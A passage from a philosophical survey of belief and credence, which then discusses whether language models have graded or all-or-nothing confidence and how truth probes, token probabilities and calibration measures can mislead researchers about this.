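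According to Clarke, Leitgeb's central theorem shows that, given some assumptions about the levels required, the claims with stably high credence are consistent and closed under logical consequence. But what you believe then depends on which possibilities you distinguish. If you only ask whether ticket 1 will win or lose, the two possibilities have probabilities 0.01 and 0.99, and the belief that it will lose is stable. That belief stops being stable when you consider the other tickets separately. Jackson therefore counts the theory as one on which belief depends on context. The theory also doesn't obviously help with the phone case. If the only possible thieves are Jake and Barbara, nothing you could learn that leaves open that Jake did it would lower your credence that he did.

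### Credence as belief about probability

Belief-first views reverse the explanation. According to Moon and Jackson, having a credence of 0.6 that it will rain just is believing that it is 0.6 likely to rain. Less precise credences are less precise beliefs, so thinking that it might rain is having some credence above 0. (One of the two authors is actually a dualist, but thinks philosophers have dismissed belief-first views too quickly.)

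This view has some attractions. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, points out that we can have complicated thoughts about probability, such as that a package is 50% likely to have arrived if the mailman is twice as likely to be back from vacation as the post office is to have lost it. Such a thought is easy to understand as a complicated belief, but hard to understand as a simple degree of confidence in some claim. The view may also explain why it is irrational to be 75% confident that it will rain and 75% confident that it won't. The two beliefs about probability would contradict each other, provided our ordinary notion of probability follows the mathematical rules.

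Moon and Jackson take these beliefs to be about epistemic probability, which is roughly how well someone's knowledge or evidence supports a claim. Before working out 567 × 123, Fred can reasonably say that the answer is unlikely to be 69,741. Afterwards, he can say that it very likely is. The answer was never a matter of chance, so only Fred's epistemic position changed. The beliefs can't be about the believer's own credences, because that would be circular. They don't seem to be about frequencies either. In David Christensen's example, someone can have a credence of 0.4 that Jocko cheated on Friday's test without thinking about how often people in some larger group cheat.

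This makes disagreement hard to explain. Suppose Lee has seen a forecast and thinks rain is likely, and you have looked out of the window and think it is unlikely. If Lee's belief is about Lee's evidence and yours is about your evidence, both can be true, and you don't disagree. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, reply that the truth of a belief about probability depends on the evidence of whoever is assessing it, though the belief isn't about anyone's evidence in particular. On their view, you should judge Lee's belief by your own evidence and call it false, even if it was reasonable for Lee.

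Lennertz discusses another objection, based on a case of Jason Konek's. A mathematician tells Amy that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Amy can't tell whether the claim is true, but she knows that her evidence settles the matter, so that the evidential probability that the package arrived is either 0 or 1. It seems reasonable for her to have a credence of about 0.5 that it arrived, yet she doesn't believe that the evidential probability is 0.5.

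Lennertz answers that Amy accepts that the probability is 50% without believing it. Accepting something here means relying on it to guide what you do in a particular situation, without being committed to its truth. One can then count this acceptance as a credence, or say that Amy has no credence of 0.5 and only acts as if she did. The first option keeps the connection between credence and probability, but it implies that some credences are acceptances rather than beliefs.

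Schwarz raises a more general form of the problem. Someone might bet on a claim and say they are confident of it, yet judge that the evidence for it is weak. They may be irrational, but the description makes sense. It wouldn't if having a credence just meant having a belief about evidential probability. Schwarz thinks Buchanan and Dogramaci could avoid the problem by dropping evidence from their account and making the truth of "rain is 60% likely" relative to a probability measure, a function that assigns probabilities to claims.

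Schwarz grants that we could then translate talk of credences into talk of beliefs about probability. But this wouldn't show that belief is more basic than credence. Unlike ordinary beliefs, a belief that is true or false only relative to a probability measure doesn't represent the world as being a certain way, and we may need the concept of credence to explain what such a belief is.

Schwarz also objects that reducing credences to beliefs about probability leaves plain beliefs with no role in explaining rational action. Standard decision theory explains such action with credences and desires, so the belief that it is 90% likely to rain would help explain why you take an umbrella, but the plain belief that it will rain would not. Giving plain beliefs a role would mean changing decision theory, and beliefs about probability would then no longer have exactly the role that credences have in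 the standard theory.

Children and animals may be a problem too, since they seem to be more confident of some things than others but may not have a concept of probability. Defenders reply that children and animals either have a simple version of the concept or don't have credences. The first answer is plausible for a child who thinks that Sally is probably at the mall, but less plausible for a dog.

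On Moon and Jackson's description, Easwaran's belief-first view reduces credences to the overall pattern of someone's beliefs, together with how they weigh having true beliefs against avoiding false ones, without relying on beliefs about probability. Suppose a true belief gains 1 point and a false one loses 9. Believing a claim is then worthwhile only when your credence in it is above 0.9, by the same arithmetic as for answering a question with a penalty for mistakes. The calculation can also be run backwards, from beliefs to credences. Given what someone believes and how they weigh errors, we can look for probabilities that would make those beliefs the best ones to have. On this view, credences summarize the pattern of beliefs, and nothing in the person's head has to correspond to each number.

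Staffel thinks the choice between graded attitudes and ungraded beliefs about probability may be mostly a choice of notation. If every theory about one can be restated as a theory about the other, little in epistemology depends on which we use. But Sturgeon thinks the question is how a particular mind works, and this equivalence wouldn't settle that.

### Two attitudes

Dualists think belief and credence have different functions. In an example from Moon and Jackson, you see your colleague Rachel's coat in the office. If a friend casually asks whether she is in, you rely on your belief that she is. If the police are investigating a murder and need a list of everyone who was there, you rely on your credence and say you are fairly confident but not certain.

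This is partly an answer to Kaplan's Bayesian challenge, that beliefs are either superfluous or worse guides to action than credences. The challenge is especially awkward for dualists, who can't say that beliefs are just credences. Belief-first theorists also challenge dualists to say what credences do that beliefs about probability can't. Jackson suggests that credences might be needed to explain the mental lives of children and animals.

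Some dualists argue that beliefs and credences go wrong in different ways. If you believed that Rachel was in the office and she wasn't, you were wrong, but if you were 90% confident, her absence doesn't show that you made a mistake, since you allowed for it. Keefe doubts that this refutes the threshold view, because the argument treats a credence as a judgment about probability. If the threshold view is right, the 90% credence may also be a belief that she was there, and that belief was false. So the argument largely assumes that belief and credence are separate states.

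A better argument is that beliefs make reasoning simpler. In an exchange with Clarke, Staffel gives the example of a partner who has promised to bring home Indian food. Staffel concludes that there is no need to shop or cook, and that there is an extra hour to write. The restaurant could be closed or the car could break down, but it would be tiresome to consider these possibilities at every step of the plan. While you treat something as true, you ignore the possibility that it is false, whereas a credence of 0.95 takes that possibility into account, so Staffel thinks these must be different states. However, in a model that uses numbers from 0 to 1, Staffel would represent an outright belief as credence 1 in a context, just as Clarke does, so the two agree on much of the formal model.

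It is less clear how much work beliefs save. Suppose you want to know how likely it is to rain at a tennis match, but can't remember where the match is. Your credence is 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and you think the chances of rain in those cities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. Taking all three into account, your credence in rain should be

0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772.

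If you instead treat it as true that the match is in New York or Boston, you can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8. This is easier and nearly as accurate.

To be coherent, though, you also have to raise your credences in New York and Boston to 0.5 each and adjust every other credence that depends on the location, as if you had learned that the match wasn't in Los Angeles. When you return to a context where Los Angeles matters, you have to restore your original credences. Staffel argues that doing this in general would take at least as much computation as the belief had saved. People with limited time and memory may have to accept some incoherence between their beliefs and credences if they want beliefs to make reasoning easier.

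Dualists also have to explain how people know when to stop relying on a belief. If you had to calculate the risk each time before relying on one, you would be doing the work that the belief was supposed to save you. The book chapter *Rationality* argues that people can't consciously reason about whether to drop a belief, because doing so already calls it into doubt. It appeals instead to epistemic vigilance, an idea from Dan Sperber and colleagues. On this account, the rational agent drops a belief when being wrong would be too harmful or when checking is easy, without deliberating first. This mechanism can fail. For example, someone who reasons badly about very large sums might face the loss of a billion dollars and not be prompted to reconsider anything they usually take for granted.

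## What would count as a credence or a belief inside a model?

The format of a language model's activations doesn't settle whether the confidence they carry is graded. Activations consist of real numbers, so everything in them is graded in a trivial sense, but this doesn't show that the model has credences. The voltage at a point in a computer chip also varies continuously, yet every voltage above a certain level counts as a 1, no matter how far above it is. Conversely, a chip can store a bank balance, which comes in very fine steps, in parts that are each either on or off.

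A number in the activations is a credence only if it varies with the evidence and the model uses that variation. Chalmers finds similar conditions, which he calls information and use, in many philosophical theories of what mental states represent. Certain neurons in the visual system, for example, represent edges partly because they fire when edges are present, which meets the information condition. The use condition concerns how a state affects later processing and behaviour.

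Suppose a prompt about the little-known botanist includes a rumour that they went to school in Sydney, then a letter that says so, and then the school's register. A credence should rise with each piece of evidence, and the model should hedge less each time. An all-or-nothing state should also respond to evidence and affect the answer, but it might stay at "undecided" through the rumour and the letter and switch to "accepted" with the register.

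### Four criteria for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) gives the fullest list of conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. This is a separate issue from whether belief itself is graded, because a state could meet all four criteria fully and still be an all-or-nothing belief.

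Accuracy means that the state mostly gets things right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. If the model has all-or-nothing beliefs, most of them should be true. If it has credences, they should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts that gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report their real credence. One such rule is the Brier score, which charges (1 − *r*)² for a forecast of *r* if the claim is true and *r*² if it is false. Someone with a credence of *c* expects to pay

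c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r².

The derivative with respect to *r* is 2(*r* − *c*), so the expected cost is lowest when *r* = *c*.

Accuracy alone is a weak test, because on well-settled questions many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth. It also distinguishes poorly between credences and all-or-nothing beliefs. If a model has accurate credences and a researcher counts every claim with a credence above 0.5 as believed, most of those claims will be true, so the credences will also pass the test for all-or-nothing beliefs.

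Coherence means that the states fit together. All-or-nothing beliefs should be logically consistent, or nearly so, and credences should obey the laws of probability. Either kind of state should also stay the same when a claim is reworded and extend to combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

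The lottery is a problem for the all-or-nothing version of this criterion, because a model with a threshold of 0.95 would have inconsistent beliefs about the tickets. Herrmann and Levinstein partly allow for this by requiring only approximate consistency. But a researcher who rejected every inconsistent candidate might reject exactly the states that the threshold view predicts.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein don't distinguish graded from all-or-nothing states here, but the two have different requirements. A graded state needs a common scale, so that 0.8 means the same for a claim about cities as for one about drugs. An all-or-nothing state needs only a common boundary between what the model accepts and what it doesn't. A probe could fail both requirements and still rank claims correctly within each subject. For example,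 its readings might run from 1 to 3 for false claims about cities and from 5 to 7 for true ones, but from 5 to 7 for false claims about drugs and from 9 to 11 for true ones. A reading of 6 would then indicate a true claim about cities but a false one about drugs.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a partly pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no single representation of truth to read.

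Use means that the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to output. This is harder to check for a belief than for a grammatical feature. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". The effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal, because true beliefs are as useful for lying as for speaking honestly. Small changes to a graded state should make some difference to the output across much of the scale, whereas changes to an all-or-nothing state should matter only if they change its category.

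The criteria concern a model's states at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over a conversation, though they think it may be reasonable to require some stability. Holton thinks resistance to reconsideration is much of the point of having beliefs, so a state could meet all four criteria and still lack something he considers important.

### Do current methods measure credence?

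Many researchers who test language models already describe them as more or less confident. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) defends three claims about this practice.

Their semantic claim is that researchers who say "the model is 80% confident" generally mean it literally, not as shorthand for a fact about token probabilities or for a useful number extracted from the model. Many of these researchers want to build honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. That distinction only makes sense if the model has some confidence to report.

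Their metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model navigates a simulated space using text commands, but so might its grasp of statistical patterns in language. A successful truth probe doesn't settle the matter either. If the strength of a model's desires happened to correlate with the truth of claims, a probe could predict truth from the desires. Even a belief-like representation of truth might only mark claims as true or false, without assigning each a degree of confidence.

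Their epistemic claim is that, even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. These methods are asking the model how confident it is, counting how often it gives the same answer, and reading its token probabilities. The results of all three depend on the user's settings. One setting is the "temperature" *T*, which divides every token's score before the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose only "Yes" and "No" are possible and "Yes" scores 1 point higher. The probability of "Yes" is then σ(1/*T*), which is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. Changing the temperature changes how often the model answers "Yes", but it can hardly change how confident the model was before the temperature was applied.

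Keeling and Street accept that the temperature used in training (usually 1), with no tokens excluded from sampling, may be a non-arbitrary setting. But they point out that we still lack an explanation of why the spread of answers at that setting should match the model's credence.

They also object that a stated confidence is partly a matter of chance, because the software draws tokens at random. This is less serious, since one can ask many times and look at the whole distribution. More worryingly, the distribution may accurately measure something other than credence, since a model with only all-or-nothing states would also produce a percentage when asked for one.

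### Can next-token probabilities give a credence?

A more optimistic proposal comes from Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?* They define a model's credence in a claim by its tendency to agree when asked about it. Add up the probabilities of every way of saying yes to "Is it the case that *p*?" and call the total *A*. Do the same for every way of saying no and call that total *D*. Then

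credence in p = A / (A + D).

If "yes" and its equivalents have a total probability of 0.6, "no" and its equivalents have 0.2, and irrelevant replies have the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Researchers can approximate this with just the words "yes" and "no". Hofweber and colleagues call the proposal the Minimal Assent Connection.

Keeling and Street consider nearly the same formula and reject it. They see no good reason to exclude replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. But they see no obvious way to combine, for example, a probability of 0.7 for "yes" with a probability of 0.12 for "probably". They add that rewording the question can change the probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude hedges because they treat a hedge as a comment on the speaker's own state. On their view, a hedge should match the speaker's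 credence but doesn't help to determine it.

Excluding hedges discards the replies that would express suspended judgment. Suppose a model gives "I'm not sure" a probability of 0.9, "yes" 0.09 and "no" 0.01. The formula gives a credence of 0.09/0.10 = 0.9, although the model would nearly always decline to take a side. The formula also assigns a number to any model that gives some probability to "yes" or "no", so it can't show whether a model has credences or only all-or-nothing states.

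Another objection, made strongly in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), is that a token's probability may reflect how often people say something. A probability of 0.7 for the next token is an estimate of how often that token comes next, and a model could estimate such frequencies perfectly while giving a high probability to a popular falsehood. If most sentences that begin "We only use" and end "of our brains" have "ten percent" in the middle, a good predictor should give "ten percent" a high probability, whether or not it represents the claim as a myth. Later training to produce preferred answers concentrates probability on those answers without making them correspondingly more accurate, so afterwards the probabilities may not even be good estimates of frequency.

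Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose consistency they controlled. According to Hofweber and colleagues, the model's probabilities appeared to track how inconsistent the text was.

Hofweber and colleagues partly accept the objection. They argue that beliefs are supposed to be true, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help predict text, even if they represent the world. On their view, such a model generally has no beliefs, but training that rewards truthful answers can turn its states into beliefs by giving them a new function. Responding to a similar argument, Herrmann and Levinstein say that a system can track truth as a means to some other goal, as humans do even though evolution selected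 them for reproducing. This seems right about mechanism, because whether a state tracks evidence and guides output depends on how the model works now, whatever the purpose of its training.

A token probability can also reflect uncertainty about who is speaking. Suppose a model is completing a dialogue and the next line answers the question "Do the stars shape our personalities?" The model assigns a 70% chance that the speaker is an astronomer, who would say no, and a 30% chance that it is an astrologer, who would say yes. "Yes" then has a probability of 0.3, even if the model represents astrology as certainly false. Training a model to answer as a single assistant should reduce this problem, but the model may still adjust its answers to what it infers about the user.

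In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss the related difficulty that small changes in a prompt can greatly change how a model behaves. One response they consider is that each session with a model creates a different agent with its own beliefs. If so, when a model says yes to a claim in 70 of 100 sessions, every agent might have a credence of 0.7 in the claim, or 70 agents might believe it outright and 30 disbelieve it. Counting answers wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

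Hofweber and colleagues also limit their proposal to "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers. The proposal doesn't work for a model that lies, which is one reason to look for the attitude inside the model instead.

### Reading attitudes and watching behaviour

Propositional interpretability is Chalmers's name for the project of finding a model's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be true. Knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to identify its attitudes. If the concepts of war and tomorrow are active, the model might be predicting a war tomorrow, planning one or just considering the possibility.

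Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. In one sample entry, a chess-playing system judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. Anyone who designs a log with credences has already assumed that judgments come in degrees. Chalmers doesn't claim that current tools could measure these credences. Researchers can train a truth probe because they know which claims are true, but they rarely have an independent record of how confident a model was, so it isn't obvious how to extend the method to probabilities.

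Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that looking inside a model won't be enough to identify its attitudes, even with better tools. They compare finding beliefs by studying activations to discovering flight by studying a single feather. Their main example is acceptance, as when a lawyer relies on a client's innocence during a trial without necessarily believing in it. An internal state of acceptance could guide output, apply to many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could do well on most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Friedman and Duede would distinguish it from belief by observing the model in many contexts and varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately. Belief should respond to the evidence, while acceptance should also vary with the stakes.

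This is a good reason to observe behaviour, but the proposed test favours theories on which belief doesn't vary with the stakes. On theories where it can vary, the test would misclassify the parent's belief about the salad in Weatherson's example as mere acceptance.

Researchers can also combine internal and behavioural evidence more easily than this dispute might suggest. Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion requires that a state affect what the model does. They emphasised internal evidence partly because, when they wrote, models did little except produce text and didn't plan far ahead. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents now break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. This gives researchers many more decisions to compare with the activations that led to them.

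### The four hypotheses

Let *E* be a model's evidence about a claim *p*, from training and from the prompt. The model might contain a latent scalar *x*, a single number that it computes for *p* and that researchers have to infer. This number varies with *E*. The model might contain a discrete state *s*, whose value is accepted, rejected or undecided. Let *k* be the instructions and stakes in the prompt, and let *b* be what the model then says or does.

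On the graded-only hypothesis, the model has *x* but no *s*, and *b* = f(*x*, *k*). Its behaviour can still switch abruptly if the prompt sets a cut-off, for instance by penalising wrong answers.

On the categorical-only hypothesis, the model has *s* but no *x*, and *b* = f(*s*, *k*). Stronger evidence for *p* systematically changes what the model does with *p* only if it changes *s*.

On the graded-then-thresholded hypothesis, the model has *x* and computes *s* from it using a cut-off *t*. If *x* runs from 0 to 1 and *t* is above 0.5, then

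- *s* = accepted if *x* ≥ *t*,
- *s* = rejected if *x* ≤ 1 − *t*,
- *s* = undecided otherwise.

At least some of the model's behaviour then depends on *s* and not on the exact value of *x*. The cut-off is part of the model and not just the best policy for the current task, though it might move with the stakes.

On the dual hypothesis, the model has both *x* and *s*, and *s* is not computed from *x* alone. Both can affect behaviour, so *b* = f(*x*, *s*, *k*). In the stolen phone case, statistical evidence might raise *x* to 0.95 and leave *s* at "undecided", while a witness's testimony that raised *x* to the same level would switch *s* to "accepted".

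| Hypothesis | Route from evidence to behaviour | Nearest philosophical view |
|---|---|---|
| Graded-only | E → x → b | Belief-eliminativism |
| Categorical-only | E → s → b | Credal-eliminativism |
| Graded-then-thresholded | E → x → s → b | Threshold view |
| Dual | E → x → b and E → s → b | Dualism |

The number *x* doesn't have to be a probability. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the weaker models they tested can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, but that they don't necessarily hold these as probabilities. Their method can also be used to estimate a cut-off from outside. For each way of wording a decision, they fitted a curve relating the inferred belief to the chance that the model acts. If that chance is σ(α + βℓ), where ℓ = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), the cut-off is where it equals one half, at ℓ = −α/β. With α = −4.4 and β = 2, for example, the cut-off is ℓ = 2.2, or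 *x* ≈ 0.90. This estimate can't show whether the cut-off comes from *k* or is the model's own *t*.

### Where the philosophical views don't quite fit

The philosophical views in the table match the hypotheses only roughly. A belief-eliminativist would expect a graded-only model, but so might someone who thinks that belief is just high credence. On the second view, *s* need not be an extra state in the model. The cut-off could come from how we use the word "belief", as it does with "tall", and a graded-only model would have beliefs whenever *x* was high enough. The graded-then-thresholded hypothesis is stronger because it requires the cut-off to have an effect inside the model.

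Credal-eliminativism and the belief-first view both fit a categorical-only model. But a belief-first model would also have numbers in its activations, as the probabilities in its beliefs, and researchers could easily mistake one of these for *x*. Holton's partial beliefs fit less well, since they seem to have at least a rough order, which the three values of *s* can't represent.

Leitgeb's stability theory falls between two hypotheses, because it makes belief in *p* depend on credences in other claims as well as in *p*. Two claims could therefore have the same *x* and different values of *s*, as with the keys and the lottery ticket when their credences are equal. A researcher who measured only one credence per claim could mistake this for the dual hypothesis. To rule out Leitgeb's view, the researcher would have to show that *s* can differ when all the relevant credences are the same.

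Weak dualism raises the opposite problem, because it predicts that *s* will be "accepted" exactly when *x* is above some level, as does the graded-then-thresholded hypothesis. Observation alone can't distinguish the two, but changing *x* directly might. *s* should also change if it is computed from *x*, but not if it depends separately on the evidence.

The Lockean thesis does not belong in the table because it concerns what one should believe, and a model with any of the four structures could violate it.

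The step from "no separate *s*" to "no beliefs" is the loosest part of the mapping. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, and Chalmers notes that a system can have propositional attitudes even if its design isn't built around them. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson go further. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, they hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them best explains its behaviour, and that having a particular kind of internal state isn't directly relevant. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor do require an internal state that represents the claim and has the right causal role.

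A coding agent might never check whether a software library is installed, write every file as if it were, and tell the user that it is. Its activations might contain only a probability of 0.99 that the library is installed and an estimate that checking isn't worth the time. An interpretationist could still say the agent believes the library is installed. A representationalist who thinks belief requires a separate all-or-nothing state would say the agent has only a high credence.

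## Why does a probe's probability not show that the model has a credence?

A truth probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 whatever the activations contain, because its last step is the function σ. An output of 0.73 for the claim about the botanist's school therefore doesn't show that the model is 73% confident in it. The model may only ever accept or reject claims, and 0.73 may be the probe's estimate of the probability that the model accepts this one.

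### Graded readings from two states

Suppose half the claims in a set are true, and a model accepts the true ones and rejects the rest. A probe reads the model's state on each claim as a number *x*. The readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of +1 for accepted claims and −1 for rejected ones. They can vary without any randomness in the model, because a claim's topic, length and wording also affect the activations, and some of that effect will lie along the direction the probe reads.

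For any reading *x*, the odds that the model has accepted the claim are

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = exp(2x).

The log-odds are therefore 2*x*, so the best possible probe outputs *p* = σ(2*x*). A reading of *x* = 0.5 gives a probability of about 0.73, and a reading of 1.5 gives about 0.95.

This probe is perfectly calibrated. The model has accepted 73% of the claims to which the probe gives 0.73, all of them true, and rejected the rest, all of them false. Yet the model isn't 73% confident in any of these claims. Similarly, a blood test might show a 73% chance that someone is pregnant, although pregnancy doesn't come in degrees. The probe also does well on the other usual measures, with an accuracy of 84% and an AUROC of 0.92. So calibration, accuracy and AUROC can all be good even when the model has no credences.

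The model's mistakes would produce intermediate probabilities even without any scatter. If 10% of the claims it accepted were false and 10% of those it rejected were true, a probe trained to predict whether claims are true would output 0.9 for every accepted claim and 0.1 for every rejected one. The 0.9 would be the share of accepted claims that were true, which the model might not represent anywhere.

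### One peak or two?

Plotting the readings to check for two clusters would not help in this example, because they form a single peak. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart, and here they are exactly two apart. A normal curve bends upwards only beyond one standard deviation from its mean, so the combined curve dips in the middle only if the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from both means. The combined heights of men and women also form a single peak because the two means are too close together.

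Real probe scores can overlap much more than this. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to science questions with a direction meant to separate right answers from wrong ones. The two groups' average scores were 0.034 apart, only 0.7 times their standard deviations of about 0.048. Normal curves fitted to the two groups would therefore add up to a single peak, even though every answer was either right or wrong.

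Two peaks are also weak evidence of all-or-nothing belief, because σ can create them. Suppose a model's confidence is graded, and the probe's scores before σ form a single normal peak at 0 with a standard deviation of 2. After σ, the probabilities have peaks near 0.02 and 0.98, with a dip at 0.5. The readings from the two-state model also form one peak when plotted as *x* but two when plotted as σ(2x). The choice of claims matters as well. If a researcher tests only famous capitals and obvious falsehoods, a graded model will give readings near the two ends because the test includes no claims that it holds with intermediate confidence.

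It is therefore better to plot scores before applying σ, and to include claims of medium difficulty. If the scatter is independent across wordings, averaging a claim's scores over four wordings also helps, because it halves the standard deviation. This puts the two states four standard deviations apart and makes both peaks easy to see.

### Smooth averages of sudden switches

Averaging over wordings works only if the model is in the same state for all of them. If it accepts a claim in three wordings (scored as 1) and rejects it in the fourth (scored as −1), the average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, which doesn't match the model's state for any of the wordings.

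Averaging over claims can also make an abrupt change look gradual. Suppose researchers give a model up to ten pieces of evidence for each of ten claims, and it switches from undecided to accepted after one piece for the first claim, two for the second, and so on. The share of accepted claims then rises by a tenth with each piece of evidence because the switching points are spread out, even though the model's state changed abruptly for every claim. The curves that Smolin and Wilder fitted to models' decisions also pool many cases, so a shallow slope could mean a gradual response or a sharp cut-off that varies from case to case.

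Psychologists have long known about this problem. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) cites an early warning from Estes that an average learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. Smith and Ell illustrated this by simulating 50 learners who each jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy, but at different points in the task. The average curve rose gradually, although no individual learner improved that way. When Smith and Ell lined the learners up by the moment each began a long run of good performance, the average curve showed the jump. People learning to sort striped patterns into two categories showed a similar jump after alignment, with accuracy rising about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next.

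Aligning the curves can exaggerate a jump, because the block just before a good run can't itself be good, or the run would have started earlier. Smith and Ell checked for this with further simulations and found almost no exaggeration at the levels of accuracy people showed. A study that aligns a model's curves this way needs a similar check.

Individual records can also turn out to be graded. When monkeys decide which way a field of dots is moving, the average activity of certain neurons ramps up smoothly, but sudden jumps at different times could produce the same average ramp. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 neurons at once and combined their activity into a weighted sum, much as a linear probe combines activations. On single decisions, the sum wandered and drifted roughly as one would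 expect if the brain were gradually adding up noisy evidence, and it helped to predict what the monkey chose and when.

Research on how language models learn is not about confidence, but it gives a good reason to plot each claim and each wording separately before describing a model's response as gradual. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that models improve smoothly with scale because they acquire many separate skills, each in a discrete step. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found that average grammar scores concealed distinct phases of training, including one in which models became sensitive to the word before the verb.

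### How a probe can hide a real scale

Probes can also make graded confidence look all-or-nothing. Suppose a model represents its confidence as a number *x* from 0 to 1, and a researcher trains a probe p = σ(k(x − 0.5)) on easy claims labeled true or false. The true claims all have *x* above 0.7, and the false ones below 0.3. Any positive *k* separates them perfectly, but a larger *k* brings the outputs closer to the labels, so training keeps increasing *k* unless the researcher limits it. A new claim with a confidence of 0.6 gets a probability of 0.60 if *k* = 4 and 0.99995 if *k* = 100.

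The activations still encode the graded scale, and the probe's scores before the sigmoid (σ) still rank claims correctly, but the probabilities are almost all close to 0 or 1. Reporting only accuracy hides even more, because it counts readings of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same answer. A probe could therefore reach 90% accuracy whether it reads two states or a thousand.

### Two early probes and a simple negation

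An early probing method had this problem built into its training. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested this method and another early one on Meta's LLaMA 30b.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks on activations from true and false statements about topics such as animals, companies and chemical elements. Levinstein and Herrmann ran their own version, in which probes tested on a topic left out of training were right 69% to 97% of the time. The highest figures were for capitals, which overlapped heavily with another topic in the training set. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 37% to 41% for scientific facts and 43% to 56% for companies. It rose only to between 53% and 63% when the training set also included the un-negated versions of the test statements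 and negated statements from the other topic.

If a probe ignored the word "not", it would be wrong about the negation of every statement it got right. A probe with 82% accuracy on the original statements would therefore have about 18% accuracy on their negations. The probes for scientific facts did better than 18% but worse than guessing, so they were probably responding in part to something like whether the words in a sentence belong together.

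The other method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), comes from Collin Burns and colleagues and needs no labels. It gives a probe many pairs of a statement and its negation. If the probe assigns them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The formula's first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80%, but Levinstein and Herrmann's probes got only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest score possible. At the last layer, the probe had satisfied the formula by detecting negation. Its average probability was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one, although only about half of each kind were true.

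Even if a CCS probe found truth, its probabilities would not reveal any degrees of belief the model has. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.4 in its negation. A probe that outputs those numbers has a loss of 0.4² = 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards the extremes whatever the model's credences are. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS could at best reveal a model's all-or-nothing beliefs.

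Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a probe's probabilities could be accurate without being the model's credences, because training penalises only the probe, not the model, for inaccurate probabilities. In their analogy, someone forecasts share prices by reversing every tip from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts do very well, but they aren't the uncle's opinions, and he goes on buying shares according to his own. The forecasts therefore carry information about share prices but fail the use condition. Following Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann add that an internal pattern must also be able to misrepresent the property it represents.

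The analogy also applies to degrees of belief. Suppose the uncle only ever says "up" or "down" and is wrong 80% of the time. When he says "up", the forecaster should give an 80% chance that the price will fall. That probability is well calibrated, even though the uncle's tips don't come in degrees.

Negation remains a problem in newer models, though the probe isn't always the cause. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) found that an internal readout of a model's verdict did worse on negated questions. But the model can also have trouble answering these questions. When "No" meant that an answer was correct, Llama-3.1-8B's own verdicts were no better than chance. If a model misunderstands a question, an accurate probe of its beliefs should score badly too.

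### Do hidden states know more than the model says?

Researchers also use probes to predict whether a model's answers are correct. If the model's activations contain a credence that its output probabilities don't reflect, such a probe should predict correctness better than those probabilities do.

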